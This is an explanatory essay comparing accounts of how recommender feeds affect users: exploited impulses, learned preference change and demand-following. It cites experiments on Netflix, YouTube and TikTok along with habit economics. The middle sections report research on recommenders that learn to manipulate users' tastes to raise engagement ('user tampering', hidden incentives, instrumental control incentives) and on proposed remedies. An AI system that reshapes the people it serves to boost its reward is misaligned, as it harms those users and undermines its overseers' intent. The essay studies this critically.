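|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Online gambling | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

If the app recommends the documentary, she goes off to gamble and gets no enrichment. If it recommends the popular science show, she watches it and gets an enrichment of 6. A designer therefore can't just rank items by what users say they value, and sometimes has to recommend something tempting to keep them from doing something worse. If she ought to be revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be one dull enough that she goes back to studying.

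The software estimates the two scores by comparing ratings with choices, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one. In simulations, this method produced more enrichment than ranking by either clicks or ratings. When the alternatives outside the app were worse than what it offered, even ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings. The researchers also used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but they had to simulate the recommendations and assumed that temptation did not influence ratings. The test shows that the method can work if people have two sets of values, but it does not establish whether people have them.

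### What the view predicts

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, nothing carries over from one session to the next. They distinguish moreishness from addiction this way because in economic models of addiction, past use changes what a person gets from later use. If the woman's feed becomes less moreish and p drops from 0.75 to 0.5, her average session shortens from five videos to three that same evening, and it returns to five the evening the old feed comes back. If the model included a habit stock, part of each change would be gradual.

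Autoplay is one source of moreishness that researchers can test by turning it off. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 regular Netflix viewers to keep autoplay on or turn it off for 10 to 17 days. Those who turned it off watched 21 minutes less a day, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. They took about 24 seconds longer between episodes, but the time between sessions didn't change. This is roughly what the model implies, since autoplay affects whether people keep watching, not whether they start.

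The experiment didn't turn autoplay back on, so it can't test the second half of the prediction. It also didn't change which programmes Netflix recommended. Shorter sessions are not necessarily better. Before the experiment, participants generally felt in control of their viewing, and they disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having.

A gradual rise in use over several months would be consistent with the view that feeds exploit existing impulses, because use can rise as the software learns what appeals to a person's impulses, even if the person doesn't change. To separate impulse from habit, researchers therefore have to hold what the software has learned about the user constant, or at least measure it.

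The view also predicts that people will want limits. At p = 0.75, the woman gets a net value of 1 from an evening's viewing, but she would get 4 if she could stop when she'd had enough. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 3 for a limit that works. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine someone who can't resist Doritos and so buys only small bags. A "smart pantry" that orders food based on what its owner eats gradually replaces the small bags with large ones, undoing the limit its owner chose.

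There is evidence that people's media use conflicts with their other goals, which would give them a reason to want limits. According to a study cited in *SwitchTube* (2026), which tests a YouTube app that lets users commit to a less tempting version, people fail to resist television and social media 76% of the time, more often than any other temptation. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites research in which more than half of all social media sessions conflicted with other important goals. Neither figure measures how much use people would avoid if they could. Economists have tried to estimate that with field experiments. Demand for limits also depends on whether people foresee their lapses. Someone who believes every night that she will stop after two videos has no reason to ask for a limit, so weak demand would not prove that self-control problems are rare.

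*Before You Scroll Again* rejects the idea that self-control is a contest between two systems. It treats each decision as a single calculation, made in the moment, that weighs the expected reward against the effort and whatever else the person could be doing. The predictions about timing would still hold, since a next video that starts by itself would still change the calculation immediately. But if there is only one system, it is less obvious why the choice a person makes on Sunday afternoon should count for more than the one she makes at midnight. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's choice should count for more.

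## The view that an optimizer will learn to change what users want

On the exploited-impulse view, a recommender finds what already holds a person's attention. Some machine-learning researchers argue that a system can also raise engagement by changing what the person wants, and that training it to maximise engagement over time will teach it to do this.

The best-known advocate of this view is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In written evidence to the US Senate (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023), he said that theory and simulations suggest that recommenders maximise clicks by gradually making users more predictable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes a blunter version from a 2019 talk. Russell said there that reinforcement learning changes the state of the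 world to maximise reward, and that in this case the state of the world is your brain, so "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

Software can get more clicks from a user whose wants are easier to predict. Suppose a woman wants cooking videos on half her evenings and football on the other half, and the software can't predict which she will want. She clicks on the first video with probability 0.8 if it suits her mood and never clicks otherwise. Whichever topic the software picks, the chance of a click is 0.4. If she lost interest in football and wanted cooking every evening, the software could always show her cooking, and the chance would rise to 0.8 even though she wanted to watch something just as often as before.

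In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues give two more reasons why some tastes yield more engagement. More content may be available for those tastes, and a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a mild interest in many.

Russell also expects this process to polarise people, because he thinks users with extreme views are more predictable. He offers this as common sense, but it is the weakest step in his argument. Someone who watches only videos about sourdough is predictable without being extreme. Predictability also doesn't guarantee clicks, since a user who reliably ignores everything is easy to predict.

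### What the argument assumes

The general argument doesn't depend on extremism. It needs four premises:

- What a recommender shows affects what users later want.
- Some wants lead to more engagement than others.
- The system's training objective counts future engagement.
- The training process can find recommendations that raise later engagement by changing users.

If all four are true, and the later gain exceeds the engagement the system gives up to get it, training will favour recommendations that change people. In the earlier example of two videos, the video that awakens a new interest loses the system 10 seconds once and gains it 5 seconds on each later night, so training favours that video whenever the discount factor γ is above two thirds.

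A recommender system can learn to change what users want without anyone intending it and without a theory of psychology. It only has to detect that some early recommendations tend to be followed by higher total engagement.

Proponents of the rival views reject different premises. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues leaves out any lasting change in users, and the harm it describes can arise even when the system optimizes only for the next item. Defenders of the demand view doubt that recommendations change tastes much. Some sceptics add that even if they do, a learner would struggle to detect the effect among everything else that influences clicks, and that catering to existing tastes brings larger and quicker gains.

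According to the designed-habit view, using a platform also changes people, but the software doesn't have to look ahead or discover anything, because product teams already know that cues and rewards build habits. Few people dispute that some tastes are worth more to a platform than others.

Deployed recommender systems differ in whether their objectives count future engagement. X's objective is a weighted sum of immediate responses, while Pinterest has deployed rewards for longer-term engagement, as *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes.

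The premises imply only that a recommender will change users where doing so gets more clicks than catering to them. Russell went further when he told the Senate that recommenders seem to maximise clicks by manipulating users rather than by learning to give them suitable content. A system can do both. Russell blamed companies' secrecy for the lack of large-scale tests, and in a 2022 paper with Carroll he acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

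These researchers also use "preference" to mean more than a considered ranking. In the 2022 paper it means whatever determines a user's choice at that moment, and Carroll and colleagues concede that this doesn't capture long-term preferences well. A "preference shift" in their sense could be a stronger impulse or a new habit. The argument applies to habits too, since building up a user's habit stock also raises later engagement.

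### Learners that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, treat the problem as a case of auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's input data caused by its own outputs. Machine-learning methods often assume that a system's data will keep coming from the same source, whatever the system does. If a program that predicts car crashes is trained on summer data and then used in snow, the data shift, but the program didn't cause the shift. The program does cause a shift if it warns drivers and they then avoid crashing. Such shifts can be good, as this one is.

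A recommender can shift its data in two ways. It can change who uses the service, for instance if inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. The average user can then become more extreme even if no individual changes. A recommender can also change the users themselves, and so what they click on. People who have seen a fake news story tend to find it more accurate afterwards, which presumably makes them more interested in similar stories.

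The measure of success that designers choose determines which changes in users improve a recommender's score. Krueger and colleagues consider a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy improves when unpredictable users leave. A company that maximises total watch time would lose by driving those users away, although it could still gain by making them more predictable.

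### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

By an incentive, Krueger and colleagues mean only that some behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. They distinguish three conditions:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
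- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

Suppose a news app could predict clicks more accurately if its hard-to-predict readers left. This creates an incentive to drive them away. If the algorithm's objective covers only the accuracy of its current prediction, the incentive is hidden, because the benefit comes later and isn't counted. If the objective covers a whole year, the incentive is revealed. Even then, the system may not drive readers away, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles make people leave, or because changing the interests of those who stay works better.

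Training can also reveal a hidden incentive when nobody has changed the objective. In population-based training, engineers run many copies of a learner and regularly replace the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Each copy may optimize only its next prediction. But a copy that happens to have made its readers more predictable will do better at the next comparison, so the procedure spreads its settings. Selection among copies therefore works over a longer period than any one copy does. In simulations, Krueger and colleagues found that this can be enough to reveal the incentive.

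If a recommender hasn't learned to change what its users want, the incentive to do so isn't necessarily absent or hidden. The system may have had too little data or capacity to learn it, and a larger model with the same objective might behave differently.

### The path through the user

A causal influence diagram helps to show where such an incentive can arise. It represents a system's decisions, the things they affect and the system's reward as points, joined by arrows that each stand for a possible causal effect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple version for recommendation. One arrow runs directly from the system's choice of posts to the user's clicks, because people click on some posts more than others. A second route runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and then to the clicks.

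Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions if influencing them is a means to more reward. The test for this compares two cases. In the first, the system shows its chosen post, a football report. In the second, it shows the same post, but the user's opinions become what they would have been after an angry political post. If the expected number of clicks differs, the posts affect clicks through opinions. There is an incentive if this holds for every policy that maximises clicks. They prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram contains a path from the decision through the opinions to the reward. The test doesn't measure how strong the incentive is. It also doesn't cover side effects, so if posts changed opinions but opinions didn't affect reward, there would be no incentive.

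Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, extend the diagram over time. They begin with two invented students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The software has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click if the next article is about national politics. To explain the difference, they add a variable, θ, that the software doesn't observe. It stands for the user's interests, opinions and beliefs, which they don't distinguish from preferences.

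Let A be a recommendation, S the software's record of recent behaviour and R the reward, with subscripts for time. The diagram then contains two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward:

Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ

Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

On the first path, which is the one the designers want, the software recommends an article, records the user's response, and receives a reward. On the second, today's article changes the user's interests, which affects their response to the next article and so the next reward. If Alice's feed made her angrier about politics and anger made her click more, the extra clicks would come through this second path. The software's reward depends on θ even though the software never observes θ.

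Kasirzadeh and Evans use the diagram to define user tampering, in which a recommender changes users' opinions or tastes to increase later engagement. User tampering is *learnable* if the system can influence θ in a way that raises its expected reward. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make, with the same training, if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

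The second definition doesn't require intent, but it is broader than the word "tampering" suggests. For example, a recommender might stop showing misleading headlines because they put readers off news altogether, but would have kept showing them if they didn't have that effect. Under this definition, it would be exploiting user tampering, although most readers would welcome the result.

### Why remedies for reward tampering don't carry over

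Other researchers had already studied reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its own reward is calculated. For example, a cleaning robot might alter its settings so that a dirty floor scores as clean. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the cause is different when a recommender changes its users, though the two cases seem similar because users' reactions determine the recommender's reward. The recommender changes how users respond to recommendations, which is part of the environment. The rule for calculating the reward stays the same, so a click is worth as much after the user has changed as before.

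Several proposed remedies for reward tampering fail for recommender systems because they assume that the hidden quantity the system might tamper with doesn't affect what the system observes next. In recommendation, that quantity is the user's interests, which affect the clicks the system observes. If engineers removed all traces of users' reactions from the data, the system couldn't learn which recommendations work.

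Another remedy is to reward the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Carey and colleagues reason that the incentive to change users' opinions requires two links, one from posts to opinions and one from the changed opinions to the reward. Designers can do little about the first, but they can cut the second by using a separate model to predict how likely the user would have been to click with their original opinions. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. The prediction must leave out the effects of earlier posts, which engineers might do by training the model on data from people who each saw only one post.

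Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that tying a recommender to a user's original preferences could work in theory, but they doubt that anyone knows how to model those preferences in enough detail. The model would also have to keep up with changes that the recommender didn't cause. If a friend gets Bob interested in politics, a system tied to his old preferences will keep showing him very little of it. To update the model, engineers would have to separate his own change of mind from changes the feed produced, and they can't do that from his clicks alone.

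### Myopic systems can change users by accident

A simpler remedy is to make the system myopic, so that its objective excludes later engagement. This removes the incentive to change people to increase later engagement, but the recommended items still affect them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) makes this point about recommenders that assume fixed tastes. These systems learn from people whose tastes change in response to the recommendations, so they change users as an unintended side effect.

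Suppose the video that keeps the woman watching for 60 seconds tonight also reduces her interest in cooking, so that she watches for only 40 seconds on later nights. A myopic system will show it anyway, as it would if the video increased her interest. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, because they don't want software to stop people from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

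In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect of the horizon with an invented user who dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one scores −100 but converts him, and each later one scores +100. Converting him loses reward over one step, breaks even over two, and gains reward over three or more. They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best the system could achieve without it, every optimal policy will change the user when the horizon is long enough.

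Some harmful influence becomes less attractive over a longer horizon. Clickbait wins a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a more far-sighted system may avoid it where a myopic one would show it. The 2024 paper reports that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues describe clickbait as a case where even a one-step system has an incentive to influence users. This is compatible with the claim that myopia removes the incentive, because they define the term more broadly. For them, an incentive exists whenever every optimal policy changes the user compared with doing nothing, even if the change is only a side effect. Everitt and colleagues count it only when the change is a means to reward.

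## The view that recommenders mostly follow demand

The argument that a recommender will learn to change its users assumes that what it shows them affects what they later want. Defenders of the demand view think this effect is usually small, because people come to an app with tastes they got from family, friends, jobs and earlier reading, and the software finds items to suit them. A woman who watches cooking videos may have grown up with cookbooks at home. If her feed disappeared, she might search for recipes or watch a cooking programme instead.

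Defenders of this view can accept that tastes change, as long as ranking isn't a main cause. Much of the evidence concerns political videos on YouTube, because critics have made some of their most alarming claims about them. In 2018, for example, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube led viewers down a "rabbit hole" of extremism.

### An audience that was already there

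Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, explain the spread of far-right videos by supply and demand. Supply grew because video became cheap to make. One person with a laptop can produce an hour of political talk in an hour, and some creators earn a living from advertising, monthly donations and paid messages during live broadcasts. They argue that the audience may already have existed, largely unserved by broadcasters, among people who had lost work or companionship, distrusted the mainstream media and had time to spare.

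An early version of the paper used the name "Zombie Bite" for the rival theory that the algorithm radicalises its audience (Horta Ribeiro, 2019). Horta Ribeiro and his colleagues had found that many people who commented on far-right videos had earlier commented on milder channels. This could be a sign of conversion, but the same pattern would appear if people who already held far-right views moved to channels closer to those views as such channels became available.

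Munger and Phillips tracked 35 right-wing YouTube channels, which they sorted into three groups from mainstream conservative to white nationalist. Views of the two more extreme groups rose from 2013 but fell steeply from the middle of 2017, even though these channels were uploading more videos. The decline began about a year and a half before YouTube started demoting far-right videos in January 2019. Meanwhile, many mainstream conservatives had joined the platform. Munger and Phillips suggest that many viewers of the extreme channels had been conservatives who watched them because nothing closer to their own views was available, and who left when something closer appeared.

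If that is right, the extreme videos hadn't given most of these viewers a lasting taste for extremism. But the data record views rather than viewers, so they can't show who left. They also don't show when each video was watched. When Munger and Phillips repeated the count in May 2020, older conservative videos had gained so many views that the earlier pattern was hard to see. They present their account as a hypothesis. They accept that earlier ranking changes could have hurt the far right, and that far-right videos may have radicalised some of their keenest viewers.

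In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) discusses Caleb, a young man whose path into and out of the far right was the subject of a New York Times podcast. That path began when YouTube recommended a video by a far-right propagandist. Munger asks how different the algorithm would have had to be to prevent what followed. The propagandist was popular, so Caleb might well have come across him anyway, and could then have watched the whole channel without further recommendations. But Munger also accepts that people are much more likely to click on a video that appears on their homepage or in the sidebar. We can't tell from one man's story how likely he was to find the videos another way.

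Munger treats demand as something that can change. Creators see which videos attract views and comments and make more of the same, so audiences and creators can radicalise each other. His starkest example is the flood of automatically generated videos for very young children, which exist because toddlers tap on the thumbnails. YouTube counts these taps as demand even though toddlers are too young to have a considered preference. A feed can therefore follow demand, as measured by taps, and still exploit impulses.

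### Bots that copy real viewers

To find out how much a recommender adds, researchers need to know what a person would have watched without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to estimate this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a large American panel, 93 from viewers of far-right channels and 32 from people who watched centrist channels almost exclusively.

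For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the person's first 60 videos in order, which gave the software the same information about all four. One bot then kept copying the person for another 60 videos. The other three followed only recommendations. One always played the first video in the sidebar, another picked from the sidebar at random, and the last picked at random from the homepage.

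The researchers gave each channel a score from left to right, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and calculated

gap = score of the videos the person watched − score of the videos the recommendation-following bot watched

A positive gap means the person's own viewing was further to the right than what the software offered. In the researchers' statistical model, the baseline gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the first video in the sidebar and 0.016 for random sidebar videos. Each far-right video among the first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003, so forty of them would add about 0.1, which is more than one standard deviation. For centrists, the difference between the person and the bots was small. The gap stayed about the same throughout the second 60 videos, which would be unexpected if each recommendation led to something more extreme.

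In another experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist user's watch history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

In the Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, Hosseinmardi says that users might have watched the same content, or worse, without any recommendations. Her team cites research consistent with this, which found that people who watch radical videos on YouTube also tend to visit similar sites, and that when the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users found conspiratorial content on other sites. The bot results cover only desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce the viewing of "borderline" videos.

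But like the automated accounts on TikTok, these bots have no tastes that could change, so they can't show what a year of such recommendations does to a person. The viewing history they copy may also result from earlier recommendations. Suppose a man wants one far-right video in ten when he joins. The software offers him two in ten, and over a year this leads him to want four in ten. A bot that copies his recent history and then follows recommendations will see two in ten, while he continues to watch four. By the researchers' measure, the software would be moderating his viewing, even though it caused the increase.

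Even the 60 videos the person watched next don't show what he would have watched without recommendations, because recommendations may have led him to some of them. He also chose from the list by taste, whereas the bots chose by position or at random. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between him and the bots "user preference", but an impulse or a habit could produce it too. They acknowledge that preferences and platform design influence each other.

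### Better recommendations and the value of watching more

If recommenders serve tastes people already have, a better one should help them find things they would like but have missed. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment.

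In the researchers' model, the appeal of title j to user i at the moment of choice is

Vᵢⱼ = μⱼ + θᵢⱼ + b

Here μ is the title's general popularity, θ is how well it suits this user, and b is a bonus added only if Netflix recommends it. When the software has too little data about less popular titles, it recommends hits instead. Someone who would love a little-known documentary about bakers is then offered a famous crime series and may watch nothing, whereas better software would recommend the documentary.

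The results fit this model. Recommendations shifted from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones, with little change for the least popular half. Concentration, measured as the sum of the squared shares of all titles, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Subscribers watched for 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more distinct titles. They also started slightly more of their viewing from recommendations, so they weren't ignoring the new suggestions and searching for popular titles.

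This is evidence against the idea that better recommenders push everyone towards the same few hits. It is much weaker evidence on whether recommendations change tastes, because θ is fixed in the model and nobody measured subscribers' tastes before and after. Both groups received personalised recommendations, so the experiment compares one recommender with a slightly better one. All the researchers worked for Netflix.

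About 80% of viewing on Netflix comes from recommendations. A defender of the demand view can read this as good matching, while a critic can reply that recommendations influence most of what people watch. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate that returning to the typical algorithm of ten years ago would reduce the number of days on which people watch something by 4%. This suggests recent improvements account for only a small part of how often people watch, though the older algorithm also personalised its suggestions.

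With the extra viewing, subscribers gave 0.57% more positive ratings in total, but the share of titles they rated positively fell slightly, so satisfaction with the average title did not clearly rise. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to watch additional titles that they liked a little less and would otherwise have skipped.

Economists point out that people can overuse a product and still value it highly. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to someone and what that person pays for it. For a free app, economists can estimate it by asking users how much they would have to be paid to give the app up for a month. The woman in the earlier example of moreish cooking videos would pay for a limit that worked, but she would also want money to give up the app, because even an evening when she watches too many videos is worth something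 to her.

The amount she asks for shows how much she wants to keep the app but not how she came to want it, and it may partly result from her past use. If a habit has made evenings without the app unpleasant, she may ask for more money to give it up now than the same videos would have been worth to her on her first night. If her friends use the app, the amount may also include the cost of being left out. If the feed has given her a stronger taste for cooking videos, that will also raise her estimated surplus.

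### Interests that keep moving

Russell expects recommenders to make users more predictable. If recommenders do so by narrowing people's interests, viewing should become more concentrated over time. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) collected 100 people's TikTok histories, which averaged about 39,000 different videos each. They sorted the videos into 100 groups using a model that processes images and sound.

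On a typical day, people spent about half their viewing time on five of the roughly 52 groups of videos that TikTok showed them. But about four of those five were different from the day before, and over about six months a person's five most-watched groups took up only about a fifth of their viewing time. The top groups' share of daily viewing didn't grow. The researchers also trained a model to predict whether someone would watch more than a tenth of a video, and it was right about 70% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

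Masood and colleagues then asked 68 people to use TikTok in ten-minute sessions and rate each one. People rated the content slightly higher when an ordinary session differed more from their past viewing. The researchers conclude that users like change and that their interests never converge. If so, a recommender that narrowed people's tastes might lose engagement.

But people can watch only what TikTok shows them. If it shows someone mostly baking on Monday and mostly football on Tuesday, that person's top groups will change, even if they would happily have watched baking both days. Some of the turnover must also be due to chance, because people saw only about 330 videos a day, roughly six from each group. And some groups are formats rather than subjects, such as people talking into microphones. If a user heard the same political message in street interviews one day and talk-show clips the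 next, the analysis could record a change of interests.

The link between novelty and ratings is weak, and it doesn't show whether people already liked novelty or learned to expect it from the feed. The study also found that the ten videos people saw just before they liked one resembled it more than the ten that came after, which is harder to reconcile with fixed tastes. Masood and colleagues suggest that a run of similar videos may make a user more inclined to like one of them, in which case the feed affects what people respond to, at least for a few minutes. They also suggest that the software may start showing other kinds of content after a like, which would require no change in the user.

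### What would change a defender's mind

A rise in use or a narrower feed is unlikely to persuade defenders of the demand view, because better matching could produce either. An experiment that measured people's tastes away from the feed would be more persuasive. Researchers could record what new users like before they open the app, randomly assign them to different recommendations for several months, and then offer everyone the same choices. If people whose feeds had favoured cooking now picked more cooking than the others did, and also sought it out on other services, defenders would have to accept that the recommendations had changed what those people wanted. If the groups made the same choices, the demand view would gain support, as it does from field experiments in which switching off personalised ranking left political opinions unchanged.

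The size of the effect would matter too. Given Munger's question about Caleb, a defender of this view can accept that a drastically different feed would change people and still hold that realistic changes to the ranking do little. The hardest result for the defender to explain would be that a modest adjustment, of the kind companies make routinely, had changed what people were looking for when they were studied months later.

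Bots could help if they copied histories from a user's first day on a platform, before its recommendations had any influence. But someone new to YouTube may already have tastes shaped by years of using TikTok.

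## How to tell an exploited impulse from a habit or a changed preference

Suppose a woman has watched cooking videos on an app for 60 minutes a day for months, and the company has logged every minute. Three simple models can explain her viewing, and each implies a different account of what the app has done to her.

### Three models of the same hour

In the impulse model, she plans to watch for 30 minutes, and temptation keeps her watching for another 30. Neither number depends on how much she watched in the past. This is a cruder version of the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an impulsive self prolongs sessions that a reflective self began.

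In the habit model, she would watch for 30 minutes if she had no history with the app, and past use adds the rest. Her habit stock, S, is a running average of her daily minutes:

use today = 30 + 0.5 × S

S tomorrow = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × use today

With S at 60, she watches for 30 + 30 = 60 minutes, and tomorrow's stock is again 30 + 30 = 60.

In the changed-taste model, she used to want 30 minutes, but the feed strengthened her interest in cooking, and she now wants and watches 60.

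The log shows 60 minutes a day in all three cases, and the records back to her first day may not distinguish them either. In the habit model, a new user with no stock watches for 30 minutes on the first day, 37.5 on the second and about 43 on the third, and gradually approaches 60. The impulse model produces the same curve if the software gets better at finding videos she can't resist, and so does the changed-taste model if her interest grows at that pace.

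Adding other people's logs creates another problem. People who watched a lot yesterday tend to watch a lot today, perhaps because yesterday's viewing caused today's or because some people have always liked the app more. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) trace this problem to the economist James Heckman's 1981 work. Their model of two million Netflix users condenses each person's viewing history into a current state of preference. They were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating the two explanations.

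Their model still predicts well. In a randomised experiment, Netflix recommended some categories of titles more often and others less. The model's forecasts of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. A company can therefore forecast what people will watch without knowing whether past viewing changed them.

### Blocking the app and offering a limit

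Suppose researchers block the app for two days. In the impulse and changed-taste models, the woman watches for 60 minutes on her first day back, because nothing in those models depends on recent use. In the habit model, her stock halves on each day away, from 60 to 30 to 15, so she watches for 30 + 7.5 = 37.5 minutes on her first day back. She watches for about 43 minutes the next day and 47 the day after. The gap to 60 shrinks by a quarter each day, and she is within a minute of her old level eleven days after her return.

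The block doesn't distinguish impulse from changed taste, but the researchers can do so by offering to lock the user's app after 30 minutes each day. She accepts in the impulse model, because the lock gives her the evening she planned, and refuses in the changed-taste model, because it would take away half of what she wants. They can also look at what she chooses away from the feed and ask her how much she would like to watch.

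| Test | Fixed impulse | Habit | Changed taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day back after two days away | 60 minutes | 37.5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Offer of a 30-minute lock | Accepts | Depends on whether she welcomes the habit | Refuses |
| Choices away from the app | No more cooking than before | No more cooking than before | More cooking than before |
| Daily use she favours on reflection | 30 minutes | Depends on whether she welcomes the habit | 60 minutes |

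### How each test can mislead

A withdrawal test only detects habits that fade during the block. If the stock shrank by only 1% a day, two days away would lower her use to 59.4 minutes, which would be indistinguishable from 60. A habit in the psychologists' sense might not fade at all in that time, since plugging in her phone could still prompt her to open the app. She might also keep the habit going on a rival video app during the block.

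A slow return doesn't prove habit either. The software has no record of those two days and may recommend worse videos at first, or she may have started a novel she wants to finish. A recently acquired taste might also weaken when she stops seeing the videos that sustain it.

Demand for a limit doesn't identify everyone whose impulses are being exploited. Some people don't foresee their lapses, and others do but want to be able to spend a long evening online when they are ill or travelling. People may also accept a lock because they think the researchers would approve.

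The woman's choices away from the feed help researchers tell a new taste from a habit tied to one app, provided they also know what she chose before she joined. But those choices may not reveal a taste for something that only feeds offer. What she picks in a bookshop, for example, won't show whether she now wants one-minute videos.

Asking her what she wants on reflection comes closest to the definition of a preference, but answers depend on how people think about their use. Instagram users felt less in control of their use when Anderson and Wood prompted them to think of it as an addiction. Her endorsement also can't show where a preference came from, because she would probably endorse it whether the feed had changed what she wants or she had always loved cooking.

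### Habit as a kind of capital

Economists often model habits with the framework in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988). A person's satisfaction at any moment depends on how much of a good they consume now and on a habit stock, called "consumption capital" in the paper, which builds up with past consumption and fades at a rate δ. A person is potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later. Becker and Murphy apply the word "addiction" to jogging, music, television and religion as well as to heroin.

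Their consumer looks ahead. Past use has to make present use more worthwhile, but that isn't enough for addiction, because the consumer also considers how a larger stock will affect them later. In a simple version of the model, consumption feeds on itself only if

(σ + 2δ) × α > β

Here σ is how heavily the person discounts the future, α is how much a larger stock adds to the value of consuming a little more, and β is how quickly additions to the stock become less beneficial or more harmful. A larger σ makes the condition easier to meet, so people who care less about the future are more prone to harmful addictions.

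If the effect of past use is strong enough, consumption doesn't settle at a moderate level. In the cooking-video example, each minute of stock adds half a minute of use, and the woman settles at 60 minutes. If it added more than a minute, her use would keep climbing. Becker and Murphy use this instability to explain why people tend to smoke either a lot or not at all. They also argue that strong addictions end abruptly, and that weakness of will isn't needed to explain this.

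Their theory fills in one of the uncertain entries in the table. A person with a single consistent plan has no use for a lock, because anyone who thought 30 minutes was best would stop after 30. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. They think both will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits outweigh the downsides of changing. So if the woman pays for a lock, she probably has a self-control problem, whether or not she also has a habit.

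The theory also suggests testing how users respond when the app announces that it will start charging next month. A forward-looking user with a habit cuts down now, because a habit is worth less if it will soon be expensive to maintain. In the impulse model, use doesn't change until the charge begins. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* applied this test to cigarettes, using tax rises that US states had passed but not yet brought into force. It found that smokers cut down in advance, but also that earlier evidence for such foresight was fragile. The result suggests that smokers look ahead, but people can foresee a price rise and still smoke more than they want to.

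### Whether tastes change at all

The idea of consumption capital comes from an earlier and more radical proposal. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes or skills.

Stigler and Becker give the example of a person who hears good music and comes to want more of it. The nineteenth-century economist Alfred Marshall treated this as a change of taste. Stigler and Becker instead say the listener wants musical appreciation, which takes time and skill. Listening builds the skill, so the next hour yields more appreciation than the last. Because the same amount of appreciation now takes less time, the listener consumes more of it, with the same tastes as before.

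With heroin, past use instead wears down the capital, so a dose yields less euphoria, and users who are unwilling to accept much less euphoria take more. Stigler and Becker extend the argument to advertising, which they argue changes what people believe a product will give them without changing what they want.

They would similarly say that after hundreds of videos in her feed, the woman can tell a good crust from a bad one and gets more out of each new video, but her underlying tastes are the same. One objection, from an opinion piece in Mises Daily, is that this makes changes in taste impossible by definition. In ordinary speech, someone who preferred chocolate ice cream last year and prefers vanilla this year has changed tastes.

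The objection has some mathematical support. If satisfaction depends on consumption and a changing stock, u(c, S), one can always rewrite it as a function of consumption alone that changes over time, uₜ(c). Both versions imply the same choices, so we can't tell from people's choices which is correct. Stigler and Becker reply that "more than a simple change in language is involved", because their approach leads to new predictions. For example, they expect a price rise to reduce the use of beneficially addictive goods much more than the use of harmfully addictive ones. They say economists should choose whichever approach gives more useful results. But their predictions depend on assumptions about how exposure builds or erodes the stock, and the same assumptions could be added to a theory of changing tastes.

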